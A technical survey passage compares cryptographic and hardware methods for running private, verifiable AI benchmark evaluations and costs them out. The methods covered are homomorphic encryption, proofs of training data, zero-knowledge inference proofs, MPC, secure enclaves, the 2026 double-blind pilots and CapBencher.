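Colombo and colleagues trained their model to distinguish only three digits, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the others. They used TFHE and built every addition and multiplication from encrypted logic gates, which is much of the reason it took nine days. The other runs used CKKS. Mihara's results come from a single set of starting weights. Mihara estimates that, with the settings in Pirillo and Colombo's software, the best attack would take about 2^121.5 operations, below the usual security target of 2^128.

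A trainer can avoid most of the encrypted computation by starting from a finished public model and training only its last layer, a form of transfer learning. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) does this with a public image network. The owner of the images can run the public layers before encrypting anything, so the encrypted part is no harder than logistic regression. Chiang also replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, which avoids dividing by an encrypted total.

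Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results for language models in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*. They adapted Llama-3.2-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, by training small LoRA matrices. A client with confidential data keeps these matrices and computes the activation functions itself. It encrypts the activations and sends them to a server, which multiplies them by the public weights. The client decrypts each product, adds the contribution of its own matrices and encrypts the result for the next layer. Because the client re-encrypts the data at every layer, the server never has to bootstrap.

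In the encrypted run, one training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU. The training error closely followed that of an unencrypted run for the first five steps. Frery and colleagues ran their full experiment of 2,500 steps without encryption. With encryption, it would have taken 100 days on that laptop at the measured speed, even with only 16 tokens per step. A data centre would be much faster, but the researchers think fully encrypted training requires too much computation to be practical for language models at present.

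This arrangement doesn't prevent training on the test set, because the client picks the data and can read everything. Neither does *SHE-LoRA* (2025), in which several participants tune a shared model on their own data and encrypt only the most sensitive part of the changes they exchange.

### Testing whether pooled data would help

*Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses encrypted training to help a company decide whether to buy data. One antivirus company has a model that recognises types of malware, and another offers to sell it more labelled examples. Before signing a contract, the buyer wants to know whether the examples would improve its model, but the seller doesn't want to reveal its labels, which took experts a lot of work, until the contract is signed.

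The programs themselves are no secret, so the second company encrypts only the labels. The two companies then repeat these steps for each batch of examples:

1. The first company runs its network on the examples without encryption. It needs the labels only to compute the error.
2. It combines the encrypted labels with its own readable numbers to get an encrypted correction for the weights.
3. It adds encrypted random noise supplied by the second company and a secret random number of its own, then sends the result back for decryption.
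4. It subtracts its secret number from the decrypted result and updates the weights in the ordinary way.

The secret number keeps the second company from seeing the first company's model. The noise hides individual labels from the first company and makes the trial model slightly worse than one trained on the real labels. The second company can therefore show that its data are useful without giving away their full value.

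On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, a model trained on the first party's share of the data was right 72.9% of the time. A model trained on the pooled data reached 84.7%, and the trial with a moderate amount of noise reached 78.2%. The trial took about 4,200 seconds, compared with less than half a second for unencrypted training. The second party spent most of this time encrypting noise, which it could have done in advance.

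The first company measures the improvement on a test set that the second has never seen. Asghar and colleagues proved that a seller with worthless labels is unlikely to pass such a test by luck. If the *m* test cases are divided equally between two classes, and the two models' errors meet a further condition, the probability of an apparent improvement of at least *d* is at most exp(−2*md*²). With 400 test cases, this bound is about 0.0003 for an improvement of 10 points, but 0.14 for 5 points.

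If the second company had the test set, it could add those cases to its data and produce a large improvement that would not carry over to new malware. The encryption would help it by hiding the labels, although the first company could still notice copies of its own test programs. The procedure also assumes both companies follow the rules. The first could, for example, lie about how many of the second company's examples are in a batch so that it receives less noise.

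### How far away is a leading model?

Colombo and colleagues' encrypted run in the table took 13,140 minutes, about 287,000 times as long as the 2.75 seconds the same training took without encryption. The estimates below use a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, defines a model as a frontier model.

A cluster of chips that carries out 10¹⁹ useful operations per second would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. If encryption made the run 287,000 times slower, it would take about 91,000 years.

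That factor comes from one tiny experiment, but there are two other ways to make the estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each example, so Mihara's GPU performed about 660,000 useful operations per second. Encrypted inference is more efficient because large models fill the ciphertexts better. You et al. ran Llama-3-8B on 128 tokens in 85 seconds, which works out to about 24 billion useful operations per second on their GPU. If encrypted weights make this five times slower, as assumed earlier, the rate falls to 4.8 billion.

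| Basis of the estimate | Hardware | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown measured by Colombo and colleagues | Cluster that needs 116 days without encryption | 91,000 years |
| Speed of Mihara's training run | One million GPUs | 4.8 million years |
| Speed of encrypted inference by You and colleagues | One million GPUs | 660 years |

The first estimate greatly understates the method's slowdown because the unencrypted run took 2.75 seconds for fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond. Mihara's speed is probably too pessimistic for large models because the network was so small. The third estimate is the most useful, but it leaves out the extra bootstraps that training requires and the time to move very large ciphertexts between machines. Mihara made training 49 times faster by moving the bootstraps and other ciphertext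 arithmetic from a CPU to a GPU. Another 49-fold speedup would still leave more than 13 years of computation.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Encrypted training hides the data, whereas an evaluator worried about contamination wants to know what they were. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call a protocol a proof of training data if it lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced a given set of weights. Their approach doesn't need FHE:

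1. The developer commits to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can't choose them to suit a later deception.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It commits to the checkpoints, the data and the training code.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
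4. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint predicts the examples just before it unusually well. Models briefly remember recent examples better than others, so a lack of this effect suggests that the developer did not train on the data it listed.

An evaluator could also apply the memory check to the test questions. If a model suddenly gets better at predicting them between two checkpoints, it may have trained on them in that interval. The signal should be stronger at the later checkpoint than in the finished model, because further training may have weakened the memorization.

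Repeating part of the training takes far less computation than encrypting all of it. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, repeating 1% would take the cluster in the example 28 hours. But a developer can hide a test set in a very small part of the training. If checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments and the developer trained on the test set in only one, a verifier who repeats ten segments at random has a 99% chance of missing it. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the repeated training never matches exactly. The verifier has to accept small deviations, and training on a few extra examples may not cause larger ones. Choi and colleagues showed that their checks catch a wide range of known attacks, but did not prove that no attack can succeed.

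Even if the record is accurate, someone still has to search the listed data for test questions, including reworded ones. The verifier also needs access to the data and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

A proof of training data is most useful when a public benchmark is older than the model, because in that case committing to the model before the evaluation can't rule out contamination.

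Later work has addressed the rounding and the secrecy separately. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer compute with extra precision and record how it rounded the results. An auditor with a different type of GPU could then reproduce the training exactly, and would detect even a small unlisted addition in any part it repeated.

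To keep the data secret, the developer can give a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the model correctly on data it had committed to. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The developer would also need a second proof that the hidden data don't contain the test. Proving that no example is an exact copy of a test question is fairly simple, but a reworded question would pass, and the verifier can't look at the data to find it.

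## Which cheaper methods give the same assurance?

A developer can commit to a model before a test by publishing a hash of its weights. Running the model afterwards is harder, because the evaluator must not see the weights and the developer must not see the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. FHE is one way to deal with it. The alternatives take far less computation and differ mainly in whom the two sides have to trust.

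### A dated hash or open weights

The cheapest method for a secret model works like this:

1. The developer puts the weights, and everything else that affects the answers, in one archive. It adds a random number and publishes the hash.
2. The evaluator writes the questions and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the archived model and publishes its answers.
4. On an agreed date, the developer gives the archive and the random number to an auditor, who checks the hash and runs the test again.

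Until step 4, outsiders must trust the developer's reported score. The prospect of an audit deters lying only if the developer can't avoid the audit. The developer might go bankrupt, claim to have lost the archive, or decide that breaking its promise would be less damaging than admitting to a false score. It could remove this doubt by depositing the archive with a notary or regulator at the start, but then someone else would hold the weights.

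The auditor's answers may also differ slightly from an honest developer's. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that ordinary floating-point results vary with the software, the batch size and the order in which a chip adds numbers. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches to tolerate, or use a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers.

A developer that is willing to give its model away can publish the weights before the test exists. The evaluator downloads them and runs the test on its own computers, without showing the developer the questions. Once the evaluator publishes the questions, anyone can repeat the test. This method gives the full statistical guarantee without requiring anyone to trust the developer, and it costs no more than an ordinary test run. For public models like the four that Qin and colleagues examined, a test written after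 their release would have been enough.

An evaluator who lacks the hardware to run a large open model can rent it, but the cloud provider could then read the test questions. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that hides the client's queries from the server and lets the client check the results. It doesn't hide the weights, which are already public.

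### A hidden test run by someone both sides trust

Evaluators usually test secret models through the developer's online service and trust the developer not to keep the questions. Some evaluators withhold their best questions for this reason. For example, OpenAI's o3 model was given only the "semi-private" test of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues say this was partly because it is hard to keep questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

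The developer and the test writer could instead send the weights and the questions to a third party. If the weights arrive before the questions exist, the score is as trustworthy as one from the FHE protocol, and the test runs at normal speed. But one break-in or one dishonest employee could expose both. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators who get access to leading models' weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as its employees. Those relationships make access easier to arrange but make it harder to convince outsiders that the evaluator is independent.

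If nobody outside can read a test, nobody outside can tell whether its questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor check a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance that 100 random ones would all pass is at most about

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

A dishonest owner could write good questions just for the auditor. To prevent this, the owner first commits to every question separately, then opens only the commitments the auditor picks. The owner must also prove that it tested the model on the same committed questions. Otherwise it could pass the audit with a good test and then run a poor one. The auditor sees 100 questions, so the owner has to trust the auditor with them.

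### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A developer can run the test on its own computers and still convince others of the score by proving that the committed weights produced each answer. This proof is the last step of the commit-sample-prove protocol described earlier, and the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the computation to check it.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums of products, and many proof systems handle these with a method called sumcheck. Suppose that the developer claims that 1, 3, 4 and 7 add up to 15. The formula

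*f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The check takes two rounds:

1. The developer adds up *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 5*x*. For *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 this gives 5 and 10, which add up to 15 as claimed. The evaluator picks a random value for *x*, say 4, for which the formula gives 25.
2. The developer sends *f*(4, *y*) = 9 + 7*y*. For *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 this gives 9 and 16, which add up to 25. The evaluator picks a random value for *y*, say 2, for which the formula gives 23.

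The evaluator then uses the developer's commitment to check that *f*(4, 2) is 23. If the developer had claimed a sum of 16, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly disagree with the true one at a random *x* from a very large range. The developer would then have to justify another false number in the next round, and the final check would expose it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

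Activation functions don't reduce to such sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, a table of all valid input-output pairs. The developer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. A basic sumcheck reveals a few values that depend on the weights, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask them with random numbers.

In 2022, Daniel Kang and colleagues proved in zero knowledge that an image-recognition network had produced particular predictions. Two years later, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* extended the idea to whole benchmark results. The developer proves each answer separately, then either publishes all the proofs together, which exposes the answers, or adds another proof that reveals only the accuracy. For the study's language model, a small version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, each proof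 covered one token and took 2,781 seconds. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-token answers one after another would take 32 days.

Proofs have become much faster since then. In the table below, the nanoGPT time comes from that study, the Sable and FlashProve times follow from figures Solberg gives, and Xia and colleagues collected the rest.

| Proof system | Model | Weights | Proving time per token |
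|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (2024) | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.69 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.023 s |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 0.009 s |

The systems ran on different hardware, with zkGPT and DeepProve using CPUs instead of GPUs. Some also spread the computation over many tokens that the model reads at once. In November 2025, *DiFR* still called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models in commercial use, citing 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

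In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only 16.15 billion of its weights for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves answers in windows of 1,024 tokens, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Each proof hides the weights and takes up about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary inference.

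At these rates, the proofs for a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions would cost about $5. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most probable one to follow the text in the window. If the text is a question with its options, that token can be the letter of the model's answer. With a full window for every question, the test comes to about a million tokens, which would take one GPU 2.6 hours at $2 an hour. The estimate for FHE in an earlier section was five days for 1,000 much shorter questions, on a model with 8 billion weights.

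For longer answers, FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token, but against a looser standard than "the most probable token". It also accepts a reply that the developer has cut short, so a developer could stop the model just before it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Sable proves every token, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which must follow from a fixed seed. It needs 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. A test of 1,000 questions would stay well below that number, but the leaks would add up over many tests.

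FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies serve the floating-point model, whose answers sometimes differ, so an honest company may be unable to prove a real response. This is less of a problem in a test, because the developer can commit to the whole-number version and run the test on it, though the score then belongs to that version. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

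Some researchers save computation by proving only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to every activation in the network. The client picks a random output, checks that it follows from the activations in the layer before, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It reliably detects a model that behaves very differently from the committed one, but it doesn't prove that each answer is exactly right, and the checks reveal some of the weights.

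Song's system also checks random samples, and it works with the floating-point model. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without detection. That may be acceptable to a customer checking that the company isn't serving a much cheaper model. But in a test, the developer could let the model write a page of reasoning and then change the final answer from B to C. A test score therefore needs a proof of every step that affects it.

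The main weakness of zero-knowledge proofs for testing is that the developer sees the questions, which can therefore be used only once. But these proofs suit tests of AI agents much better than FHE does, because the developer can run the model at normal speed while it uses tools and produce the proofs later. The evaluator would have to run the tools itself or record their results, since the proof covers only what the model did with those results.

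According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the same commitment can later show customers which version of a model is running, a use that drew particular interest at the workshop.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides the questions as well as the weights. In one common form, the two sides split every secret number into random shares. Working modulo 100, for example, the developer splits the weight 3 into 71 and 32, which add up to 103, and the evaluator splits the input 4 into 58 and 46. Each side keeps one share of each number. To add the two secrets, each side adds its own shares. One side gets 71 + 58 = 29 (mod 100) and the other gets 32 + 46 = 78. These results add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100, although neither side has seen the other's number.

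Multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages. Before the test, they prepare shares of two random numbers and of their product, for example *a* = 5, *b* = 6 and *ab* = 30, which neither side knows. They then reveal only the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 4 − 6 = −2. These look random, because *a* and *b* are random. The product of the two secrets is

3 × 4 = *ab* + (−2)*b* + (−2)*a* + (−2)(−2) = 30 − 12 − 10 + 4 = 12.

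Each side can compute its share of this result from its shares of *a*, *b* and *ab*. A language model performs billions of multiplications, so the two sides exchange enormous amounts of data even with efficient methods for multiplying whole matrices.

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues used TRUCE, a platform for running secret tests, to compare an ordinary computer that both sides trust, a secure enclave, and an MPC system called EzPC. All three used H100 GPUs. EzPC used two machines connected at 24 gigabits per second.

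| Model | Test questions | Trusted computer, per question | Enclave, per question | MPC, per question | MPC traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 10,000 | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 3.2 TB |
| BERT-base | 1,821 | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama2-7B | 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

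With Llama2-7B, MPC took about 230 times as long as the trusted computer and exchanged 39 gigabytes per question. Sending that much data at 24 gigabits per second takes about 13 seconds, roughly the whole measured time, so the network was probably the bottleneck. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also attributes much of MPC's overhead to communication. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, transferring the 199 terabytes would take more than 18 days.

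MPC is still far faster than FHE for small models. EzPC would need 40 minutes for all 1,821 sentences of the BERT test, compared with an estimated 61 hours for FHE with encrypted weights. But MPC requires both sides to keep their computers running and connected throughout the test, whereas with FHE the evaluator can work alone once it has the encrypted model.

EzPC assumes that both sides follow the protocol, though they may try to learn more than they should. A developer that broke the protocol could send false shares and corrupt the result. Other MPC systems protect against this, usually with more computation. MPC alone also doesn't hold the developer to one model, because the developer supplies the weights when the test begins. The developer would have to prove that its shares match an earlier commitment to the weights. Without that proof, it still can't fit the model to questions it has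 never seen, but it can switch models between tests in response to the scores.

Rajore and colleagues wrote that MPC protocols were using less communication every year, so current protocols probably need less traffic than their table shows. TRUCE did not offer zero-knowledge proofs of a score, but these proofs can now handle a model more than fifty times the size of Llama2-7B. Enclaves were already fast in 2024, and in 2026 a developer used one to let outsiders test a secret model.

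### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave protects data with hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine therefore can't read the data, even if it inspects the memory chips.

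The two sides also need to know which software will handle their data. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records that layer's hash, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The signed list is called an attestation. A user includes a new random number in the request so that nobody can answer with an old attestation. The user then compares the hashes with the expected ones. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so the comparison is of little use unless the source code is public and anyone can compile it into exactly the same file.

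Trask and colleagues note that an enclave's protection fails if the secrets in its chip leak. Song adds that users must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. A successful attack could expose the weights and test questions, because the enclave has to decrypt them to use them.

### The double-blind pilots of 2026

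On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside organisations had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the weights or showing Google the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that contracts and no-log services have long protected outside tests, and presents the enclave used in these tests as an additional technical safeguard.

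In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

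Both tests used PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations approve and run computations on each other's secret data. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side rents an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. Each side requests an attestation and checks the software.
3. The two sides upload the model, the test and their code through encrypted connections, and approve each other's code in the way described earlier.
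4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

In the AVERI test, the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. This is a big advantage over FHE, under which only the key holder could have read the responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

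Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead below 5%, but they cite a 2023 article by NVIDIA, the chip's manufacturer, and report no timings of their own. The TRUCE measurements mostly support the figure. The enclave added about 1% to the time for Llama2-7B and about 18% for BERT-base, which took little more than a millisecond per question, so even a tiny fixed delay adds a large percentage.

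The technical report admits several limits:

- Gemini's software includes proprietary parts. Replacing them with open-source code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the automatic check that hidden code calls only approved functions didn't cover everything. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't compile an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys.
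- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These limits matter more because Google owned both the cloud provider and the model under test. Enclaves normally protect a user as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against that user. The setup protects well against accidents, such as a log file of test questions ending up in the next round of training. To rule out deliberate cheating, the evaluator would need a different cloud provider, an independent attestation service, and code that it can check completely.

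In a smaller trial in 2024, most of the time went to writing and approving the computation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset, as stand-ins for a secret model and secret data. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. After the 2026 pilots, Trask and colleagues again name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

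The next technical step is to use many GPUs together. The AVERI test ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models have trillions of weights and need clusters. In a cluster, data travels between GPUs, so those connections need encryption too, and the timing of messages could reveal something about the model.

### Did the pilots fix the model before the test existed?

The procedure hides the test but doesn't establish that the model is older than the test. The report describes no dated commitment to Gemini's weights, and the reserve prompts already existed, so the protection against training on them depended on their secrecy. If a prompt had leaked from one of the companies that supplied the prompts, the enclave would not have prevented training on it.

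The developer could close this gap with almost no extra work by publishing a hash of its weights before the evaluator writes the questions. During the test, the enclave would hash the weights it had loaded and include the result in its signed output, and anyone could compare the two hashes. Rajore and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for the questions, in which the enclave receives both the test and the commitment to it and checks that they match. Neither arrangement needs a zero-knowledge proof, because the enclave can read both the weights and the questions.

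With this addition, an enclave does everything the FHE protocol is meant to do, at nearly full speed and even for long answers. However, it requires trust in the hardware and in the companies that operate it.

### Publishing a test without all its answers

*CapBencher*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes some cheating visible in the score. Each question has several correct answers, and the publisher picks one at random for the answer key. For example, "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" has two correct answers, 23 and 29, and the key might accept only 29. If every question has two correct answers, even a model that always gives a correct answer should score about 50%, unless it was trained on the key.

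A score far above this cap suggests that the model has learned the key. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that has not learned the key has at most a 0.7% chance of scoring 55% or more on 1,000 such questions, and at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of reaching 60%. Tuning a model to the reported scores also triggers the alarm if it raises the score above the cap. The researchers report that the alarm accurately detected such fitting across a variety of benchmarks, models and training methods.

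However, this check can miss substantial cheating by a weak model. Suppose the model can work out the true answers to 60% of the questions, which would give it a score of 30% without cheating. By the earlier formula for leaked questions, memorising a fifth of the key raises its expected score to 44%, still below the 50% cap. The expected score exceeds the cap only when the model has memorised more than about 29% of the key.

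A developer can also avoid detection by having experts solve the published questions and training the model on all the correct answers. The model would then score about 50%, the same as a model that could answer every question without such training. The method therefore works best against leaked answer keys, and less well against developers who study the questions.

The cap also makes a test less precise. A 10-point difference in real accuracy becomes a 5-point difference in the score, so the test needs about four times as many questions to separate two models equally well. The technique could still be useful in a hidden test, because a score above the cap would reveal that a developer had the answer key before it finalized its model, which a commitment can't do.

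### The methods side by side

The times in this table are for 1,000 questions of about 100 tokens with one-token answers. The zero-knowledge proof time is for FlashProve and allows 1,024 tokens per question. The FHE time is the estimate from the section on costs, which assumes encrypting the weights makes the computation five times slower. "Normal" means the time the model takes without protection, which was 53 seconds for Llama2-7B in the TRUCE measurements.

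| Method | Fixes the model first? | Hides the weights? | Hides the test from the developer? | Whom to trust | Time for 1,000 questions | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hash, opened later | Yes | Yes, except from the auditor | No | Developer until the audit, then the auditor | Normal | No limit |
| Open weights | Yes, if released before the test exists | No | Yes | Evaluator, until it publishes the questions | Normal | No limit |
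| Developer's online service | No | Yes | Only by contract | Developer | Normal | No limit |
| Trusted third party | Yes, if the weights arrive before the test exists | Yes, except from the third party | Yes | Third party | Normal | 7 billion weights in TRUCE |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, with a dated commitment | Yes | No | Only the cryptography and the software | 2.6 hours for 400 billion weights | 400.7 billion weights |
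| MPC | Only with an extra proof | Yes | Yes | Both sides to follow the rules, in EzPC | 3.4 hours and 39 TB of traffic for 7 billion weights | 7 billion weights in TRUCE |
| Secure enclave | Only with a dated hash | Yes | Yes | Chip manufacturer, cloud provider, attestation service | 54 seconds for 7 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not published |
| CapBencher | No | Depends on who runs the model | Hides only which answers the key accepts | Publisher of the test | Normal | No limit |
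| FHE with encrypted weights | Yes, if the weights arrive before the test exists | Yes | Yes | Evaluator, unless someone repeats the computation | About 5 days for 8 billion weights | About 1 million encrypted weights |
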